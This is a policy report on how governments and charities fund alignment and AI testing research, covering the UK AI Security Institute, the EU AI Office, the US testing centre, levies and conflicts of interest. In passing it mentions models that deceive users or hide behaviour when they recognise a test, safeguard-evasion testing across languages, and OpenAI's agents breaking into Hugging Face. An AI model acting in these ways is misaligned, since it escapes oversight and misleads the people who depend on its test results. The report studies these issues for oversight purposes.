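Grant-holders can also get cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, which lets a university run experiments it could not otherwise afford. But these credits normally buy the use of a model that a company already sells. They do not give researchers a company's training records, early versions of its models or the weights of its unreleased models, which many of the missing studies on propensities would need.

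### No second round

When the institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute lost some of its leaders that year. Irving and members of the alignment team founded a non-profit called Sequent, now called Resolution. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move to the Cabinet Office came the same summer. Any of these changes could have made a second round harder to run, since the alignment team had supported the grant-holders, but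 the institute has not said that they did.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a promise of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The full amount is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on this kind of research in the year before the Alignment Project began.

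Coefficient Giving and Resolution took six weeks to get from their first conversation to a confirmed grant. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed about 15 weeks from launch to decision, for grants of at most £1 million. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the institute ran an open competition with hundreds of applicants, while Coefficient Giving was dealing with one organisation. But a public funder that wants to keep good researchers has to compete with offers like this. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and non-profits usually pay, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

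Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work. It argues that these systems have recently become good enough to make real progress, and that researchers have more ways to check an answer in theoretical work than when they try to raise a score in an experiment. The second argument is fair, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a model's score on an alignment test can rise without the model becoming more aligned. However, checking a proof only shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and researchers still need experiments to test whether those assumptions fit a real model. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so it too would need a developer's help to study flaws that appear only in the largest models.

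The outcome is mixed for the government. More alignment research will probably get done than if Irving's team had stayed, and Resolution will pass some of its grant on to other researchers. But the government doesn't choose Resolution's questions. Resolution wants either to find ways of aligning AI with higher confidence or to show why this is hard. Those aims overlap with what a regulator needs, but a private funder has no duty to pay for the dull work of validating a test that an official must rely on next year.

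### The money in the 2026 Budget

The institute is not short of money overall. The government pledged the institute £240 million in the spending review of June 2025, according to Out-Law News, a site run by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Alignment Project's grants would have come to only 11% of that sum even if the institute had paid for them all itself.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 included another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is part of a further £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office says will cover the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury announcement also includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects.

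The £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards. Some of it could go to outside researchers, and the total is more than four times the cost of the Alignment Project. But new models keep arriving and ministers want information about them immediately, so urgent tests could easily use up money that might have gone to slower research. Requests from other offices left little room for long-term research at the NRC, and the institute may need a protected budget for validation research to avoid the same result.

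### ARIA's bet on proof

ARIA also contributed to the Alignment Project, and the same spending review gave it at least £1 billion for high-risk research of all kinds. It launched its own alignment programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with £59 million. The programme set out to obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

The idea works best for a well-defined task such as balancing an electricity grid. Experts build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what counts as safe, for instance a maximum load for each line. An AI system then proposes a controller for the grid, with a proof that the lines will stay within their limits. A simpler program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" lets the controller operate only if the proof is correct.

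Such a proof would be far stronger evidence than a clean record in 3,000 test runs, because it covers every situation in the mathematical model, though nothing outside it. If the experts leave out the fact that power lines sag in hot weather, the grid may still fail even though the proof is correct. Writing down what counts as safe is also much harder for a general assistant that answers emails and writes software than for a power line.

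ARIA does not test models or make decisions about them. It can therefore spend years on an idea that may fail, and it has no testing method of its own to defend, but nobody at ARIA has to use the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal would combine the two bodies' strengths. The institute would help choose the questions and lend its technical staff, and ARIA would contribute its experience of running research programmes.

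### Effective, weak or too close to the companies?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, so it is not independent. Finding ways around a model's safeguards also takes different skills from measuring its propensities. But the institute's test of how wording affected GPT-6 Astra was the kind of propensity research a regulator would need.

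The Alignment Project has also had some success. It brought economists, physicists and statisticians into the field, and it showed that many more researchers wanted to work on alignment than the fund could support. The institute thought at least 101 of the 800 applications deserved a closer look.

The main argument that the institute is too weak is that it has no guaranteed access to models. The 17-day wait after the White House's request was nearly a quarter of the time between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. More money would not have shortened the wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and only legislation could give it a right to the models. Even a British law might not help much if the American government told American companies to refuse.

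The grants' small size is another weakness. Quinn, writing about the February announcement for the news site DIGIT, asked whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's explosive growth. The £27 million looks smaller still next to Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. But a small fund can be worthwhile if it pays for work that nobody else would do. The FDA's Critical Path Initiative started with less, and C-Path's consortium still produced kidney tests that any drug company could use.

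Others might worry that the institute is too close to the companies. It depends on them for models, recruits from them, has a research agreement with one, and runs a fund that several contribute to. The new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this shows that a company has changed a finding. The institute's findings about Astra are unlikely to have pleased OpenAI, and the institute's letter to Burnham warned of growing risks. Still, outsiders see only the results that are made public, and the risk of losing access gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

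Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest one way for the institute to gain influence without a licensing power. The government could require independent testing of the AI it buys for critical infrastructure, the institute could help write the requirements, and the national accreditation service could certify firms to do the tests. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. Developers that wanted those contracts would then have a commercial reason to pass tests the institute had helped define, but other developers could still ignore the tests.

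## The EU AI Office, the US testing centre and the network of safety institutes

The EU's AI Office can force developers to hand over documents and give access to their models, which the British institute cannot do. But its main contracts for outside work on testing are worth €9.08 million, less than a third as much as the Alignment Project. The American testing centre has no such legal powers and little money, although most of the leading developers are American. The AI Office and the American centre both belong to an international network of institutes that runs joint tests.

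### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules have applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among these risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The office can therefore ask for evidence about alignment as part of its ordinary work.

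Suppose a developer reports that its new model hardly ever deceives users. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the office demand the documents behind such a claim. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. If the office finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce it or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, about a thousand times the value of the office's testing contracts.

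The office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its first tool of choice, and to use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. It has held these dialogues since 2025 and has learned how several rival developers test their models, much as the FDA learns about rival companies' failed drugs. If three developers' deception tests shared a flaw, the AI Office might be the first to notice.

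The office's power to evaluate a model has limited use for research. Christoph says the office can use it when a developer's documents are insufficient or when the office's scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk. These conditions probably would not let the office demand ten successive versions of a model just to find out whether a test still works. A developer could agree to such a study, but the office would then depend on developers' goodwill, as the British institute does.

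The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027, but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will receive reports of serious incidents as part of this role. Researchers could use these reports to help validate tests, by checking whether the models with the worst results later caused the most incidents. But the reports will also add to the work of an office that Christoph already considers understaffed. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by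 2030.

### Sixty advisers and six contracts

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve in a personal capacity, supports the office. A warning from the panel can lead to an evaluation. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. Some of the office's staff also do research. In February 2026 the journal Science published a paper by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening developers.

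However, the office has turned to contractors for most of its new tests. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts, worth €9,080,000 in total according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover one type of risk each: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how AI interacts with society. The sixth is for software to run complicated tests of AI agents. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, not from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

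The loss-of-control contract is the most relevant to alignment. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, values it at €1.8 million, a fifth of the total, and says it covers systems that become too autonomous, deceptive, or hard to control or align with human values. The CBRN contract is also worth €1.8 million and the cyber contract €2 million, so the office is paying about as much for loss-of-control tests as for CBRN tests or cyber tests. If the loss-of-control contract runs for three years, it provides €600,000 a year, enough for perhaps five researchers before computing costs.

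FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, leads the consortium that won the CBRN contract, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes a three-year plan. FAR.AI will first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a disaster might happen and what test result should cause alarm. It will then build tests around those scenarios, try to break models' safeguards, and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI will also help with the manipulation contract. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical contract, which runs to the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO.

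The contracts therefore connect each test to a decision from the start, which many academic grants do not. A researcher proposing an alarm threshold must consider what the office would do when a model crosses it. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the notice inviting bids, covers risk models, thresholds, new tests, reporting templates and evaluations on demand. Its weakness is that it omits a study of whether the test results predict what models do after release.

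The notice also says that the new tests will be private to the Commission, which keeps developers from training models on them. This protection may not last, because when the office runs a test through a company's servers, the company could record the questions unless the access agreement forbids it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The FDA published the software for its heart model, and outside researchers answered with a simpler formula. Nobody outside the Commission and its contractors could improve on a private deception test in this way. The scientific panel could examine the tests in confidence, and the Commission could publish old scenarios after replacing them. Researchers could then at least check the method, though on older models.

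### The American centre

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI).

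Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's total for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

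The Trump administration wants to spend more, and asked Congress for $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The figure in NIST's own slides is $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would go on testing American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and for published evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values."

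Whether a model favours one political view is a propensity in the broad sense, but it is a different question from whether the model deceives its users or exceeds its authority, and the request mentions neither of those. In *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the officials presenting the plan name cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models, and the general state of AI progress. The five focus areas the centre presented in March 2026 were also mostly about adoption, security and competition with China.

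The centre has people who could work on alignment. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. The small role of propensities in its plans therefore seems to reflect what the government wants from it more than a lack of expertise.

Other parts of NIST may also do relevant work. Congress told the agency to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million of that for the centre. In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. They named interpretability as part of that work but proposed no separate amount for it.

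### Access without publication

The centre has better access to models than its budget would suggest. On 5 May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements let it test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or no safeguards.

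Such versions would also be useful for propensity research. If a system refuses to attack a computer network, the refusal could come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks the request. An evaluator can find out which by switching the filter off, but the agreements are voluntary, so the developer has to consent.

The larger problem is that other researchers can no longer learn much from the tests. In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented an executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing them. Some results, such as instructions for making a weapon, may have to stay secret, but it is harder to see why the failure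 rate of a deception test would.

The centre still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much AI improves people's performance on a task. In the simplest uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and another only ordinary tools, and compare how well they do. This measures what a model enables people to do, but provides little evidence about how the model itself would tend to behave. Another recent document covers how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, which is closer to the problem the British institute had with Mythos 5.

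Transformer argues that the centre has the right expertise but has been sidelined. It points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models list weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, since the centre might have reported its findings privately. The evidence that the centre has little influence is stronger. It seems to have tested a model days before the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer concludes that political advisers largely decided the outcome.

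The centre has also changed leaders repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. Validation studies take years, so a programme of them would need to continue through changes of leadership.

### The bills before Congress

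A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law, so that a future administration could not simply close it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the current appropriation but less than the administration requested for 2027. The six-year total of $120 million is less than the £120 million that the British institute received in a single Budget. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

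Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million. At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the right figure was probably close to $100 million. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money, mainly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

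A more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The centre would then resemble a regulator that decides which tests auditors may rely on, so it would have a practical reason to find out which tests work. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it did so. It had not been introduced by the summer and had little chance of passing in this Congress.

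The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would fund voluntary standards, test facilities and prizes for solving research problems, according to Congress.wiki (2026). A prize could suit interpretability, because judges can plant a flaw in a model and reward the first team to find it. It suits validation less well, because showing that a popular test predicts nothing is valuable but hard to specify as the winning entry. Another House bill would make permanent a national programme that gives academics computing power and data, but not access to companies' unreleased models.

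### What the institutes have tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. It has no authority over developers. Its most concrete work has been three joint tests, which were designed more to work out how institutes should run evaluations than to find the safest model.

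The first was a pilot in November 2024, led by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering in several languages, and whether it made up facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. Because the model was downloadable, no institute needed a company's permission to test it.

The second, in February 2025, tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or give in to attempts to get around their safeguards. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. AI graders and human reviewers did not always agree, and their reliability varied. The institutes concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, better-tested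 instructions for the AI graders and clearer instructions for the human reviewers.

Differences in grading can make identical models look different. If two identical models each leak private data in 10% of runs, a grader that catches 90% of the leaks will measure a rate of 9% for one, and a grader that catches 60% will measure 6% for the other. A government comparing the two results might conclude that the second model was a third safer.

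The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist in fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States did not.

Agents add more ways for results to differ, because testers must decide which tools to provide, how long to let the agent work and how many attempts to allow. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so the institutes must first agree on what to measure. Wording had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra in the British institute's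 test, which suggests that propensity tests could be at least as sensitive to such choices.

The leak and fraud tests come closest to propensity testing, since they examine what an agent agrees to do. They were not designed to detect a model that hides its behaviour when it recognises a test. The exercises resemble the early trial exchanges of seismic data. A useful next step would be for several institutes to run the same deception test on the same model organism, to find out how much of the disagreement between their results comes from their methods.

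### Comparing the bodies

Several smaller institutes could contribute to such work. Canada's institute opened in 2024 with C$50 million from the government over five years, some of which pays for academic research. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million, though the centre also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. Japan's institute is part of a government information-technology agency, and South Korea's is part of a state electronics laboratory.

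The amounts in the table are not directly comparable. Some cover a body's whole budget, and the European figure covers only the six contracts.

| Body | Legal power over models | Money | Share spent on alignment evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, order withdrawal and impose fines | €9.08 million in contracts, over about three years | About 20% (the loss-of-control contract); staff research and Horizon Europe grants unknown |
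| US centre | None; voluntary agreements | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including a loan | Unknown; plans emphasise cyber, chemical and biological capabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; voluntary access | Roughly $80–90 million a year, plus partners' contributions to the £27 million Alignment Project | Unknown; the Alignment Project mainly funds ways to make AI safer |
| Canadian institute | None | C$50 million over five years | Unknown |
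| Japanese institute | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korean institute | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singaporean institute | None | S$50 million for the original centre, including other subjects | Unknown |
| International network | None | No known common research fund | Unknown; members have run three joint tests |

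## Keeping publicly funded alignment research independent of developers

A developer has five ways to influence research it does not run. It can give money, control access to its models, hire or lend the people involved, steer the choice of questions, or restrict what the researchers publish. Regulators in older fields have faced all of these problems. The best evidence is about the influence of money and comes from medicine.

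### How sponsorship affects results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour (1.19 to 1.51).

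Sloppy methods don't explain the difference, since sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers think a sponsor can affect a study, including how it frames the question and which results it reports. For example, a well-run trial could compare a new drug with too low a dose of the old one. Similarly, an AI study could carefully measure how often a model deceives people, but only in situations where it has nothing to gain from deception.

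Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. The review is more cautious, rating the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, which would improve their results without any bias.

Joint funding of the kind HEI uses may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders, though researchers may have been studying different questions in the two groups.

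Alignment research is often closer to basic science than to a clinical trial, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about how sponsorship affects basic science. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* even found the opposite pattern in animal experiments, where those without industry money showed larger benefits from statins, which lower cholesterol. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored experiments drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

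One possible explanation is that a company wants accurate results from animal studies before it pays for human trials. AI developers also have good reasons to want accurate tests for their own use, but their incentives change when a regulator uses the results to decide whether they can release a model.

### Gifts from developers and from people who own their shares

OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and other developers also contributed. The conflict of interest is much less direct than when a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, because the UK institute ran the competition and the fund was not meant for evaluating any particular company's models.

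The arrangement still leaves some room for influence. The AI Security Institute says on the project's website that the "coalition of funders" may consider larger projects in future, but does not explain there how much say each donor has. The project also offers grant-holders investment from private funders to develop commercial products. A researcher who hopes to sell a tool to developers has a reason not to embarrass them, even if they did not fund her grant.

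Charities could replace the developers' gifts, but the charities' own wealth increasingly depends on the same companies. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on how highly frontier AI companies are valued.

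Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In October, the company had committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main funder of the organisations meant to oversee the company.

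Even without an improper instruction, a researcher who hopes for a grant might go easy on Anthropic or concentrate on its rivals. A damaging finding could also reduce the money available for safety research. For example, a charity with $1 billion, 60% of it in one developer's shares, would lose $120 million if a finding cut the share price by 20%.

The funders have partly addressed this problem. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it would be a poor choice of funder for research that evaluates Anthropic.

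Coefficient's original money came from its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. In 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. That should stop them from profiting personally, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if the shares rise.

Recipients also worry about having to return money, as some charities did with grants from the FTX founders' fund after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. An interviewee in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* replied that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. That reply doesn't address the worry about influence.

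Grant recipients can cite their published work as evidence of their independence. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credits from them. Its October review harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence. This shows that an organisation can criticise a developer it depends on for access, but it doesn't show how often others withhold criticism.

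### Gifts, user fees and levies

A company making a voluntary contribution decides how much to give and can stop when it likes. User fees and levies are both compulsory, but they create different pressures. A user fee pays for a particular service, such as reviewing an application, while a levy is a legal charge on a whole industry.

Congress introduced user fees for new drugs in 1992, when companies often waited more than two years for a decision. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy an approval. However, the law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance targets with the industry. One target is to decide on 90% of standard applications for entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review.

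The companies therefore have a say in how fast the FDA works, but not in its individual decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed this, saying the agency's own data did not support it.

A safety institute that relied on user fees could face the same pressure. Developers might agree to pay if the institute promised a result within two weeks, because speed is easier to measure than the quality of a propensity test. Apollo could not draw a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, partly because it had only three days with the model. A fee agreement would need to protect testing time and set aside money for validation.

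In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends mandatory industry fees to keep regulators and outside evaluators independent, and suggests charging developers above a certain size. It argues that AI regulators need funding similar to that of other safety regulators. Britain's civil aviation regulator had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator had about £90 million and 700 staff.

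Even a very small levy would raise a useful amount. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, which is $68 billion a year if that rate continues. A levy of 0.1% would raise

0.001 × $68 billion = $68 million

from this one company. That is more than four times the US testing centre's total funding for fiscal 2026, including its loan. A single smaller country would raise far less if it could only charge for local sales. If 5% of Anthropic's revenue came from Britain, the same levy there would raise $3.4 million.

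Britain has already replaced voluntary payments with a levy in the gambling industry. The payments funded research and treatment related to gambling harm, and critics thought they gave gambling companies too much influence. Since April 2025, the companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, which also contributed to the Alignment Project.

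A levy on revenue has its own problem, since the research budget grows when the industry sells more. A government can avoid this by setting the budget first, then dividing the cost among developers according to their revenue. The NRC similarly starts from its budget when it sets annual fees.

### Who controls access to the models

Public money does not help much if researchers cannot get the models they need. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, a request that affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

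Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request was meant to ensure American systems were secure first. A government caused this 17-day interruption, so a better contract with the developers might not have prevented it. But Kelly notes that Anthropic had also declined to submit a model earlier that month.

Interruptions in access are particularly damaging to long studies. Suppose researchers want to follow a model's propensities through ten successive versions and have a 90% chance of getting each one on time. Their chance of getting all ten on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

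Outsiders cannot always find out the terms of voluntary agreements. The American government finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Researchers planning a study need to know which model versions they will receive and for how long.

Legal rights of access are more dependable than voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the FDA can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but mainly when it is enforcing the law. A right meant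 to support research would have to let officials study a model before they suspect a problem, and keep studying later versions.

Legal rights also have drawbacks. A company that has to share certain records may stop volunteering others. A British law could also leave an American developer facing conflicting demands if its own government told it not to comply.

Interpretability research is more exposed to these problems than propensity testing. Anyone who can buy access to a model can test its propensities by sending it prompts and counting how often it misbehaves. The developer may hide the chain of thought or close the researcher's account, but the researcher can at least start testing. Interpretability tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders need the model's internal activations, which developers do not supply with their ordinary products.

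Researchers can develop interpretability tools on models that anyone can download. These models are not very far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two leading downloadable models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a probe that works on one model may fail on another, so researchers have to test it on a developer's newest model before they can draw conclusions about that model. They may also need the training data and earlier versions to find out where a flaw came from.

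As a compromise, the developer could run the researchers' code on its own computers and return the results. This keeps the model secret, but the researchers have to trust the developer not to change anything. At Halden, some employees altered instrument signals before customers saw them. To catch accidental errors, researchers could ask the developer to run the same code on a downloadable model for which they already know the correct results. To guard against deliberate changes, they would need to run the code themselves, perhaps on the developer's premises or on secure government computers.

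### Staff who move between companies and government

The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. She wrote that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. ARIA and Anthropic both help fund the Alignment Project. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

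The letter does not accuse Clifford of misusing his position. Recusal could keep him out of a decision about an Anthropic grant, but it works less well for a chair, who also influences an organisation's general direction. HEI's stricter rule bars current employees of its sponsors from sitting on its board.

Hiring is harder to restrict. The UK institute recruits from developers because their staff know how to train and test advanced models. Some of the institute's staff will probably want to work for developers later, which might make them reluctant to offend those companies. Regulators usually respond with cooling-off rules. Senior American officials cannot lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and former officials of any rank can never represent a company to the government on a specific case they worked on personally. British rules can restrict the most senior officials for up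 to two years.

OpenAI's two latest flagship models came out 75 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release about five models in a year, so a complete one-year ban on working for developers would set a researcher back and make it harder for the institute to recruit. Technical secrets may be out of date within a few months, so a longer ban could apply only to lobbying and to cases the person worked on.

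Shares are easier to deal with. The FDA bars many of its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates. An AI institute can more easily apply the same rule to recruits from Anthropic, who can now sell their shares on a stock exchange.

Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, are a quick way to share knowledge. They carry less risk when a government researcher goes to a company than when a company's employee joins the team that judges its models. A developer's engineer could still help an institute build general software, as long as she does not see rivals' confidential results. Researchers who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook, which is why the NRC has traditionally limited its resident inspectors to seven years at the same plant. Transluce's staff will spend only six weeks on their pilot with OpenAI, so they are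 more likely to have too little time to understand what they see than to adopt the company's outlook.

### Choosing the questions

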